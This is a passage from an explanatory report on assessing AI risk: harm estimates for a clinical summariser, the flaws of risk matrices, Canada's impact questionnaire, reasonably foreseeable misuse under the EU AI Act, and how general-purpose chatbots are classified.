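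Omissions deserve at least as much testing as hallucinations, because readers find omissions harder to spot. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* draws on 147 comments from 10 doctors who used AI summaries of patient records. The doctors reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

Assessors tend to overestimate the catch rate. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. All but one sent at least one flawed reply, according to Medical Economics, although three quarters considered the drafts safe. A simulation with 20 doctors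 can't establish the rate for discharge letters, but at a catch rate of 30% the example would produce 7 injuries a month instead of 4. A hospital can measure its own rate by planting omissions in test letters and counting how many its doctors find.

The weakest input is usually *h*, the share of uncaught errors that hurt someone. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers 100 emergency visits and rates the average error as having low potential for harm, but it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. A review of 30 studies of medical summaries, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, found only one that analysed the risk to patients. The 5% would therefore have to come largely from clinicians' judgement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests a way to record such judgements. Assessors give the range of levels each scenario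 could reach on a six-level scale of harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic.

### Stating the uncertainty

Since the catch rate in the example is a guess, the assessor should vary it. If doctors catch 40% of the omissions, 120 get through and injure 6 patients a month. If they catch 80%, 40 get through and injure 2. The assessor should report a range of 2 to 6 injuries, with 4 as the central estimate. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would prevent about two injuries a month, which the hospital can compare with the cost of a second reader.

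The other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose the omission rate is between 1% and 3%, and the share of uncaught omissions that injure someone is between 2% and 10%. With the same range of catch rates, the estimate runs from 0.4 to 18 injuries a month. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together, so this range exaggerates the spread. More evidence would help most on the injury share, because it varies fivefold and the other two inputs vary only threefold.

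The monthly count of injuries would vary by chance even if every input were exact. With an average of 4 independent injuries a month, about one month in fifty would have none and about one in fifty would have more than eight. But software errors are often not independent. ISO distinguishes random faults, such as a part wearing out, from systematic ones, which recur whenever a particular combination of inputs arises. A model that omits a dose written in an unusual format may omit every dose written that way. According to ISO, there is no agreed method for estimating the probability of systematic faults, so manufacturers should concentrate on preventing them.

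A short trial can be falsely reassuring. At the example's rate of 4 injuries per 10,000 letters, a trial of 500 letters has an 82% chance of producing no injuries, so a trial without injuries doesn't show that the risk is zero. By a common rule of thumb, if a harm has not occurred in *n* cases, its rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 500 letters, that upper limit is 0.6%, or 60 injuries a month.

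Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which providers exploit such gaps, for instance by collecting little data so that no harm shows up. A provider can also choose a convenient event to estimate. The probability that a given discharge letter injures someone is 0.04%, but the probability that at least one letter does so in a given month is about 98%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low rating will quote the first. Gasiola and colleagues would therefore require estimates under several interpretations.

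The estimate also needs a baseline for doctors working alone, because they forget things too. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research showing that conventional reports are often late or incomplete. In a Dutch hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones a doctor had written. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the AI versions were less complete but about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors' own. The summariser in the example prevents one injury a month if doctors working alone would cause 5, but adds three if they would cause 1.

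### Matrices, scenario scores and questionnaires

Many organisations place each risk in a grid of probability and severity instead of multiplying the two. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, allows this. The sample matrix in van Vroonhoven's guide has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity (minor, major, critical and fatal). Each cell marks the risk as negligible, as unacceptable, or as one that the manufacturer should try to reduce further.

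A manufacturer can estimate the probability of harm, *P*, as *P*₁ × *P*₂, where *P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and *P*₂ is the probability that the situation leads to harm. In the example, the hazardous situation is a letter that goes out with a serious omission. *P*₁ is therefore 2% × 40% = 0.8%. *P*₂ is 5%, so *P* is 0.8% × 5% = 0.04%.

The manufacturer decides whether 0.04% counts as "remote" or "occasional", because it defines the levels and chooses whether to count harm per use, per device or per hour. ISO advises setting the criteria for acceptable risk before the assessment starts, so that the results don't influence them. Where nobody can estimate the probability, the criteria can rest on severity alone, much as in the severity-first approach. Van Vroonhoven stresses that the matrix is optional and is not the criterion for accepting a risk. Several small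 risks that are each acceptable alone may be unacceptable together.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, start from a scenario and score it with four factors borrowed from climate research. The first is the hazard. Exposure covers the people and values within its reach, vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to hurt, and response means the safeguards already in place. Hazard and response determine likelihood, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine severity. The factors can also reinforce one another. In the paper's example, a tool that predicts reoffending, poor training data do more damage if the model is opaque, because nobody can spot and correct the bias, and more still if the judges don't understand data. The two results then go into a matrix that gives one of the AI Act's risk levels:

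| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in some cells differently, but the first column is a bigger problem because it covers such a wide range of probabilities. Under this matrix, a discharge letter poses a "minimal" risk whether its chance of causing a serious injury is 0.04% or 19%. If the assessor calculates the probability per month instead of per letter, it rises to 98% and the same letters become an "unacceptable" risk.

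Risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating, a fault that Cox (2008) calls range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* They can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a light harm has a severity of 1 and a serious harm has a severity of 10. A 19% chance of the serious harm has an expected severity of 1.9, and a 61% chance of the light harm has an expected severity of 0.61, yet a matrix can rate the first risk as minimal and the second as high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects examples of such reversals, including one involving fuel leaks under an American military standard.

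Cox shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can do worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common. The people who fill in the matrix also introduce errors, and JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, lists centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the known flaws. Narrower bands at the low end, each several times wider than the one below it, would at least separate 0.04% from 19%. A matrix is safest for displaying estimates that the assessor has already written down.

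Novelli and colleagues add a second step, which checks whether the resulting class is proportionate. They adapt a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I*ₓ × *W*ₓ) / (*C*ᵧ × *W*ᵧ)

*I*ₓ is how much the restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, and *C*ᵧ is how important it is to protect the competing value. *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the general weights of the two values. The scores are 1, 2, 4 or 16, and the paper proposes accepting any result from 1 to 4. Above 4 the restrictions are too strict, and below 1 they are too soft. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) also puts the estimate before the balancing test.

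For the reoffending tool, the value served is public safety, with an interference score of 16 and a weight of 4. The competing principle is criminal culpability, with a score of 4 and a weight of 4. The result is (16 × 4)/(4 × 4) = 4, just inside the range. If an assessor gave culpability a weight of 2, the result would be 8 and the class would fail the test. It's hard to say what evidence could show that the weight should be 4 and not 2, and Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can assign binding numbers to fundamental rights in advance. The formula usefully makes an assessor's value judgements visible, but they are still subjective.

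Canada's federal departments use a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when they automate an administrative decision. The current version, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Questions about data account for 55 of the risk points, and questions about impact for 52. The remaining risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

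In Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. It then divides the score by 169 to find the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that. Higher levels bring stricter duties. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages employment insurance work show a score of 30, which places it at Level I. That level does not require peer review or public notice.

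The questionnaire is practical. A department can complete it at the design stage, before anyone has error rates, and must publish the results, so outsiders can challenge them. But the points don't estimate expected harm. They add up, whereas the chances in the discharge example multiply. A system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would reach 52/169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". (A system that dangerous would probably pick up points elsewhere too.)

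The 80% rule also means that a single safeguard point can change a project's level. A project with 90 risk points and 61 safeguard points scores 53%, which is Level III. One more safeguard point lowers the score to 45%, which is Level II. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a project look safer on the risk questions. Scores from different years are hard to compare, because an earlier version of the tool from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had only 51 risk questions and 34 about safeguards. The team in charge calls the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

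### Harms without a natural unit

Harm to rights is hard to measure, partly because it may leave no visible trace, as Gasiola and colleagues point out. Assessors can count injuries and lost hours, but an asylum applicant whose interview summary leaves out part of the story may lose a fair hearing, even if a complete summary would have led to the same decision. Someone whose data have leaked may suffer mainly from the fear of what others will do with the data. People also value the same thing differently. A house, for example, may be worth far more to its owner than its market price.

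Courts sometimes award money for such harm. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. It is much harder to put a sum on damage to free expression or the rule of law. When the Commission assessed the likely effects of the AI Act in 2021, it concluded that it could not express the impact on fundamental rights in money.

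The usual alternative is to rank harms. An assessor can say that wrongly refusing asylum is worse than delaying it without putting a figure on either. Gasiola and colleagues note that courts produce such rankings whenever they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. Assessors can also rate features such as gravity and duration from low to very high. These ratings can't be used in arithmetic, though, because "very high" is not a fixed multiple of "low". The weight formula turns the ranks into 1, 2, 4 and 16, which adds information that the ranking didn't contain.

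It is therefore better to describe harm to rights in words alongside the numbers than to average it into them. For the asylum summariser, the assessor would name the right to a fair procedure, say how many applicants it concerns and how seriously an omission could affect them, and explain whether an appeal could repair the damage. Mantelero (2025) recommends combining expert evaluation with the participation of the people whose rights are at stake. Former applicants may know better than engineers which details of a story tend to affect the decision. Gasiola and colleagues add that harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose, so no amount of time saved could offset it, although strict conditions may be justified instead of a ban if the harm is very unlikely.

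Harm to public trust is even harder to estimate, because no single output destroys it. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar problem on social media, where one post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but thousands of posts may affect it a lot. Political persuasion raises the same difficulty, since a tiny effect on each voter could decide a close election. An assessor who looks at one interaction at a time will miss these effects, so the assessment should cover the whole population over a year or more. Surveys can track trust in a hospital or an election office, but many other events affect the answers, and surveys detect a fall in trust only after it has happened. The assessor can still record how many people the system reaches, which way it is likely to push them, how bad the result could plausibly get, and what evidence would change that view.

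## Anticipating uses the developer did not intend

The hospital in the last example could estimate the harm from its discharge letters because it knew what it was using the summariser for. A provider that sells software to thousands of customers does not know what each of them uses it for. An employer may buy a meeting-transcription tool to take notes and then use the transcripts to rate staff, and an estimate that covers only note-taking will omit the risk from those ratings.

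Many developers don't document even the uses they intend. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 32,000 model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with AI models. Only 17% to 23% of the cards had anything in the sections on intended uses and on bias, risks and limitations.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

No provider can prepare for everything people might do with its product, so the AI Act limits the task to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Misuse in this sense includes well-meant use, such as when a manager pastes a transcript from the transcription tool into a chatbot and asks who contributed least.

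The idea comes from product safety, where engineers have long had to plan for unintended uses such as standing on a chair or opening a paint tin with a screwdriver. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines foreseeable misuse as unintended use "which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". That includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and habits predictable from users' collective experience. Suppliers should design for the habits they know about, even though they often feel that customers are using the product wrongly.

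The AI Act's preamble uses the same phrase, "readily predictable human behaviour", in *Recital 65* (European Commission), and ties it to the characteristics of the particular system, so an assessor has to argue from what this tool makes easy or tempting, not from what AI in general might do. An employer with a searchable archive of everything its staff say in meetings will predictably search it. A use that is possible, but that nothing about the tool makes likely, is not readily predictable.

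CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from Europe's standards bodies, notes that foreseeable misuse may be intentional or unintentional. The German consultation on the draft closed only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) notice, so the wording could still change.

Makers of medical devices also separate foreseeable misuse from "abnormal use", such as sabotage, gross negligence or deliberate disregard of safety information, according to the consultancy Johner Institute. Its example is a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator. Even here the distinction is blurred, because alarms that go off too often give staff an obvious reason to silence them. Whether the user acted on purpose is a poor test, and it is more useful to ask whether enough people in that position would have both the motive and the means to do the same.

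Illegal uses are also hard to classify because EU product law generally counts only uses that could result from lawful and predictable behaviour, while the AI Act's definition doesn't contain the word "lawful". A cautious provider will therefore assess predictable illegal uses too, such as reading employees' emotions from their voices.

The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019) note that it can be difficult to separate "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios from "totally unperceived" ones. Assessors may include the latter anyway, on the reasoning that their probability is always very low and so they can't distort the result. This reasoning is reasonable for a chainsaw but weaker for software. A use can go unperceived simply because the assessor lacks imagination, and a single popular video may then bring it to a million users within two months.

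### What the provider must do about it

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the steps that the provider of a high-risk system must repeat throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
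3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from data gathered after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in step 1.

Providers probably have to reduce the risk of foreseeable misuse as well as estimate it, although the list, read literally, requires only the estimate. Misuse first appears in step 2, but the measures in step 4 respond to step 1, which covers only intended use. However, Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks found in the whole process as far as is technically feasible, and Recital 65 refers directly to mitigating foreseeable misuse.

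The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Under Recital 65, a provider doesn't have to give the system extra training to deal with misuse, but is encouraged to consider it. The instructions for use should still describe any foreseeable circumstances that may create a risk, so that the deployer can take them into account.

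A bigger gap is that Article 9 covers only high-risk systems. Rating employees is a high-risk use, but a tool sold purely for meeting notes is not a high-risk system, so Article 9 does not require its provider to consider that an employer might use it to rate staff. An employer who does this may take on a provider's duties under Article 25 by changing the tool's purpose, but only after the tool is already in the workplace.

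The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow this gap. Under them, a tool marketed for almost any use can count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class has a selfish reason to list unintended uses, because it can't exclude a use it hasn't thought of.

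### Listing uses by changing one thing at a time

The European Commission advises product-safety assessors to start with a scenario in which the intended consumer follows the instructions, then add scenarios with other consumers and with small or large departures from normal use. The same approach works for AI if the assessor starts from the five-part description of the intended use.

It helps to start by listing what the system can do, regardless of what it is sold as. A typical meeting-transcription tool records and transcribes speech, attaches a name and a time to each passage, writes a summary and keeps everything in a searchable archive. Anyone with access to that archive can work out how long each person spoke, who interrupted whom, who arrived late and who mentioned being ill, although the provider advertised none of these uses.

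The assessor then changes the purpose, the AI user, the AI subject and the degree of reliance, one at a time:

| What changes | Intended use | Changed use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attendees look up what the team decided | Attendees look up who spoke most, to judge performance |
| AI user | People who were at the meeting | An executive who was not there |
| AI subject | Colleagues | Applicants at a job interview |
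| Reliance | A memory aid that attendees correct | The only record, which nobody checks |

Changing one feature of the intended use at a time shows which change creates the risk and keeps the list short. With five options each for purpose, user and subject, and three degrees of reliance, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 possible uses. Changing one feature at a time gives only 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 uses besides the intended one.

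The drawback is that the most harmful uses tend to involve two changes at once. An executive reading the transcripts to catch up on a project is probably harmless, but reading them to find out who is talking about joining a union is not. Changing the purpose as well also turns notes of a job interview into a ranking of applicants. The assessor should therefore combine the changes that looked worrying. Pairing the four in the table adds only six uses.

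COMPAS would have been a fairly easy case for this method. Replacing the corrections officer with a judge gives the disputed use, and the officers' reports already went to judges. (It is easy to say this now, of course. Hindsight makes most misuse look foreseeable.)

It also helps to consider people who are affected by a system without using it. The European Commission gives the example of a chainsaw user who wears protective goggles while splinters fly into a bystander's eye. In a transcribed meeting, the equivalent of the bystander is an absent colleague whose work the others discuss and whose name is now in the archive. Considering only the most vulnerable person is not enough either. A transcription error may do the most damage to an employee with a stammer, but if few employees have one, a milder harm to everybody else could be the greater risk.

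The other prompt is the phrase "interaction with other systems" in the Act's definition. Suppose an employer exports recordings and transcripts of its meetings to a second AI system that scores each employee's mood. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about how a person's voice sounds. Scoring the recordings would therefore fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work. Scoring the transcripts probably wouldn't, because text is not biometric data. An assessor who looks only for banned uses will therefore miss the scoring of transcripts, even though being marked as "negative" may harm an employee just as much in either case.

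### Ranking the uses and deciding when to stop

The next step is to rank the listed uses by likelihood. A use is more likely if somebody gains from it, if it takes little effort, if people already use similar products that way and if nothing prevents it. Rating staff by speaking time is likely by all four criteria, since managers have to fill in appraisal forms anyway and a number saves them from having to argue for their ratings.

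For each use, the provider can multiply the number of customers by the share that will adopt it, the number of people affected at each customer and the share of those people who suffer serious harm, such as losing a job or a promotion unfairly. The figures below are invented, for a provider with 1,000 employers as customers:

| Use | Employers that adopt it | People affected at each, per year | Share seriously harmed | Serious harms a year |
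|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating staff by speaking time | 5% | 100 | 2% | 100 |
| Searching for talk of a union | 0.5% | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| Ranking applicants by transcript | 4% | 50 | 2% | 40 |
| Disciplining staff on an unchecked transcript | 10% | 2 | 10% | 20 |

The search for union supporters ties for first place, although ranking by likelihood alone would put it last because it is the rarest use in the table. It also infringes a fundamental right, so an assessor who prioritized severity would deal with it before any other use.

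The adoption column is the least certain, partly because the provider influences adoption. If the next version of the tool shows every manager a chart of speaking time, adoption might rise from 5% to 25%, which would raise the expected harm to 500 people a year. So the assessor should redo the ranking when the product gains a feature, even one that seems harmless.

It also matters who ranks the uses. Most of the AI developers in the study by Herdel and colleagues thought uses of facial recognition were only slightly to moderately risky for society, while the researchers' tool put more than half of the same uses in the high-risk or prohibited classes. The developers weren't necessarily wrong, because a legal class doesn't measure danger. But a gap that wide is a good reason to have someone outside the development team rank the list separately.

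No number of scenarios is correct, and the European Commission leaves the choice to the assessor. It says authorities that inspect products on sale can act once one scenario shows a serious risk, without assessing the others. As a rule of thumb, a scenario can reach the highest risk level if the injury is in the top two of four severity levels and its overall probability is above 1 in 100.

A provider can't use that shortcut, because under Article 9(5) the remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. A more suitable rule is to stop when new candidates no longer change what the provider would do. If it has already decided to let customers remove names from transcripts, it gains little from listing "rating staff by number of questions asked" separately from "rating staff by speaking time". The new candidates should come from a different source than the old ones, because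 other people may think of uses the team has missed. The provider should also record the uses it rejected and why, because Recital 65 calls for documented explanations and a rejected use may seem more plausible a year later.

### Asking a language model for uses

A language model can suggest possible uses within minutes. To test the quality of such suggestions, Herdel and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to act as a senior specialist in facial recognition and list the technology's uses across 46 domains, 40 of which came from the AI Act and its draft amendments. The model described each use in the five-part format and labelled it as existing, upcoming or unlikely.

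The model produced 138 uses and rejected eight as unlikely, including facial recognition for plant diseases. Of the rest, 91 already existed and 39 were upcoming. To check for gaps, the researchers collected 75 uses from 97 academic papers and found 72 of them (96%) on the model's list. They matched the lists loosely, counting "detect fatigue in individuals" as the same use as detecting tired drivers. They also accept that full coverage is practically unattainable.

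One of the three missing uses was smart glasses that show the names and social media activity of the people the wearer looks at. This use is arguably more worrying than much of what the model did list, so 96% coverage doesn't mean the list captured 96% of the risk.

The list included uses that were new to the people who might need it. The team showed it to 12 developers and 13 compliance experts. More than half of the uses rarely came up in the developers' work, and 48% rarely came up in the compliance experts' work. The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of three million papers and found no discussion of 16 of the uses, including verifying asylum seekers' identities and spotting illegal loggers. They suspect the model picked these up from news and social media.

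A similar prompt, which asked GPT-4 for three uses in each of 46 domains, produced the mobile and wearable uses that Constantinides and colleagues later classified. Two of the researchers judged that 128 of the 138 results (93%) already existed, nine were upcoming and one was unlikely. The method is therefore good for listing existing uses but much less impressive for anticipating new ones. The two studies also share three researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence that the method works.

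The design of the prompts explains some of the limits. A quota of three uses per domain gives farming as much space as policing, and in the facial recognition study the model tended to invent things in domains with few real applications, such as farming. Both prompts also asked for applications, not for ways a customer might abuse the product. The facial recognition prompt treated a use as "unlikely" if it lacked value or practicality, which could remove uses that only someone who wants to do harm would see a point in. Herdel and colleagues add that a model's built-in safeguards may make it leave out risky cases, and that a long list can give readers a false sense of security.

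An assessor can get more out of a model by asking about a specific situation. Asked to "list the uses of meeting transcripts", a model will probably list the ones a provider would advertise. It is more likely to produce something the provider had not considered if the assessor asks, "A manager has to dismiss two people from a team of twelve by Friday and has a year of transcripts. What might the manager do with them?"

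### Asking the people affected

A workshop can add to a generated list, because employees know things about their managers that no one has published. Recital 65 calls for providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but doesn't specify when that is. For the transcription tool, a provider might invite a few employees, a union representative, a personnel manager, someone who speaks the company's language as a second language and someone with a speech impairment. The provider could show them what the archive contains and ask what they would fear and what they would be tempted to do with it.

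Even a small group can suggest new domains. After taking all the domains they could from the AI Act, Herdel and colleagues asked eight members of their own research group to think aloud about the areas that affect their lives, from the personal level up to public policy. The session added six domains to the existing 40. But the participants were colleagues aged 22 to 45, so we can infer little about what asylum seekers or warehouse workers would have added.

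The results of a workshop depend heavily on who attends. People may keep quiet about a bad practice if their employer is in the room, and those with the most to lose often have the least time to attend. A workshop of eight people also can't show how common a use is, so their suggestions belong on the list of candidates and not in the adoption column. Organisations that represent many workers can partly make up for this. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the European Trade Union Confederation has been helping to develop the draft standard on AI risk management, which will also cover high-risk systems in workplaces.

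### Learning from incidents and from real conversations

Incident databases collect reports of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. Herdel and colleagues suggest using the AI Incident Database to supplement what a language model knows. An incident is strong evidence that a use is foreseeable, since someone has done it. A provider that ignores a well-documented misuse of a competitor's product will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have expected the same misuse of its own.

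Such records lag behind events, because a use has to begin, do harm, attract attention and be reported to whoever keeps the database. They also overrepresent harm that people can see. An employee who misses a promotion because of a speaking-time score may never learn that the score existed, and so can't report it. Official reporting may not fill the gap. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An unfair appraisal would qualify only if it breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission warns that accident statistics for ordinary products may likewise contain nothing about a foreseeable use. Finding no incidents in a search is therefore not evidence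 that a use is safe or rare.

Providers of online systems can find unintended uses more directly by analysing what their customers type. Reading private conversations is intrusive, so Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio that analyses them in bulk. Clio automatically anonymises the conversations, condenses them into general descriptions and groups these by topic, so that analysts see patterns instead of individual chats. Because Clio starts from the data, it can reveal uses that nobody anticipated, whereas methods such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, require the testers to know roughly what they are looking for.

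*Clio* (2024) describes three ways the company has used the tool for safety. Analysts looked for coordinated misuse that can't be seen in any single conversation. They watched for "unknown unknowns" at uncertain times, such as the launch of a new capability or the run-up to a major world event. They also checked where the company's automatic safety filters reacted too often or too rarely. The analysis can also reveal differences between groups of users. For example, conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elderly care.

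The published results leave out business customers, including everyone who builds Claude into other software. That omission would be serious for the transcription tool, because an employer who rates staff is likely to do it through a business account or another company's product. A provider that looked only at consumer conversations could conclude that hardly anyone uses the tool to rate staff.

It is also hard to judge consequences from topics. A cluster labelled "writing staff appraisals" might include conversations in which managers correct their grammar and others in which they ask the chatbot whom to dismiss. Even a full conversation doesn't show whether the manager followed the advice or what happened to the employee. There are also no logs until people use the system, so this method can correct a list of foreseeable uses but can't produce the initial list. For that, a new provider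 has to draw on its competitors' experience or use the other methods.

### Checking whether the predictions come true

The two studies of generated uses compared their lists with published papers and practitioners' opinions, but neither checked which uses people later took up. The 96% coverage therefore measures how well GPT-4 recalled uses that researchers had already written about, some of them years earlier, rather than how well it predicts future ones. Practitioners' ratings can't fill this gap, because compliance experts thought wide adoption significantly more likely than developers did, and only data on actual adoption could show which group was right.

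A provider could run the missing test on its own product. It would date its list of expected unintended uses at launch, leave it unchanged and compare it two years later with the uses found in logs, complaints and incident reports. Suppose the list had 30 uses, 12 of which occurred, and the provider found 20 unintended uses in all. The list's precision would be 12/30, or 40%, and its recall 12/20, or 60%. Low recall is the more serious problem, and the eight missed uses deserve a closer look than the 18 false alarms, because they exposed people to risks nobody had assessed, whereas the false alarms only wasted some effort. Providers of high-risk systems will have to gather much of this data anyway, since Article 9 requires them to evaluate risks identified after release.

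## Assessing general-purpose systems that have no single purpose

An assessor could start from the meeting-transcription tool's intended use and change one feature of it at a time, but a public chatbot has no single intended use to start from. People use the same chatbot to write a wedding speech, fix a spreadsheet, compare job applicants and ask whether to leave a marriage, and the provider intends most of these uses only in a very general sense.

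The European Commission's page of legal definitions defines a general-purpose AI system as one that runs on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other AI systems. It also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By this definition, an assessor can't say how well a system performs if it has no intended purpose.

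Listing more uses doesn't solve the problem. If a provider described 100 uses of its chatbot and varied each in the 14 ways tried on the transcription tool, it would have 1,500 uses to assess, including the original 100, and its customers would still think of others. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, warns that the purpose and risk class of agents can also be hard to identify.

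### The Commission's draft answer

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover systems with no single purpose in their general principles, mainly in paragraphs 10 to 14. The Commission asks providers to describe every context in which they intend people to use the system, leaving no ambiguity about its scope. Paragraph 12 covers providers that don't give such a description.

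The assessor reads everything the provider has written about the system, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system then counts as high-risk, even if most customers use it only for emails.

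Three imaginary chatbots with the same abilities would probably fare as follows:

| How the provider presents the chatbot | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| "For any task", with no mention of high-risk uses | High-risk |
| "For any task", with terms that forbid hiring decisions and an advertisement in which a manager shortlists applicants | High-risk, because the advertisement contradicts the terms |
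| For writing and coding, with every document clearly ruling out hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses | Not high-risk |

Paragraph 10 separates the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to bring uses within the intended purpose. The two paragraphs are consistent only if the provider's exclusions determine how a use is classified. A foreseeable high-risk use then counts as intended until the provider consistently rules it out, and as misuse afterwards, even though the chatbot can still do the same things.

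Law firms differ slightly on how strict paragraph 12 is. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes it as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and one that may be hard to rebut. Many providers explicitly promote their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses. Because the guidelines are a non-binding draft, a provider could also still argue in court that the Act ties purpose to what the provider specifies, and that staying silent about a use does not specify it.

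A provider that accepted the high-risk classification would have to show that its chatbot is accurate enough for hiring, credit scoring and every other listed use the provider hadn't excluded. Most providers will probably find it cheaper to exclude them all. That would satisfy paragraph 12, but the chatbot could still rank job applicants just as well as before.

### Article 25: the deployer becomes the provider

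Suppose a hotel group uses a chatbot whose provider says in every document that it is not for use in hiring. The group gives the chatbot a standing instruction to score each CV out of ten, and its managers interview the applicants with the highest scores.

Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments. The hotel group would therefore have all the duties of a provider, including risk management and technical documentation, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The chatbot company stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the chatbot that everyone else uses.

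This rule complements paragraph 12. It applies only to a system that was not already high-risk. If the chatbot company had marketed its product for every use, the system would already have been high-risk and the duties would have stayed with the company. If the company set clear limits on use, the duties pass to a customer that goes beyond them.

The hotel group may find these duties very hard to fulfil because it has never seen the model's training data or test results. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help by handing over enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. By excluding high-risk uses, the chatbot company therefore both stays out of the high-risk class and avoids having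 to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

Another paragraph of Article 25 might help the hotel group. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That paragraph does not contain the exception for clear exclusions, so the hotel group could ask for such an agreement. But a company that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one and could close the account instead.

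It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A standing instruction to score every CV looks like a change. A manager pasting in two CVs just once is a harder case, although the effect on those two applicants may be the same. DLA Piper reads the draft as placing the burden on whoever determines and directs the high-risk use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

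Who enforces the rules depends on who made the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose model and interface come from the same company, as they do with OpenAI's ChatGPT. National authorities generally supervise systems that one company builds on another's model. If these authorities cannot get the information they need about the model, they can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, but the hotel group cannot request information this way.

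### When the user is a private person

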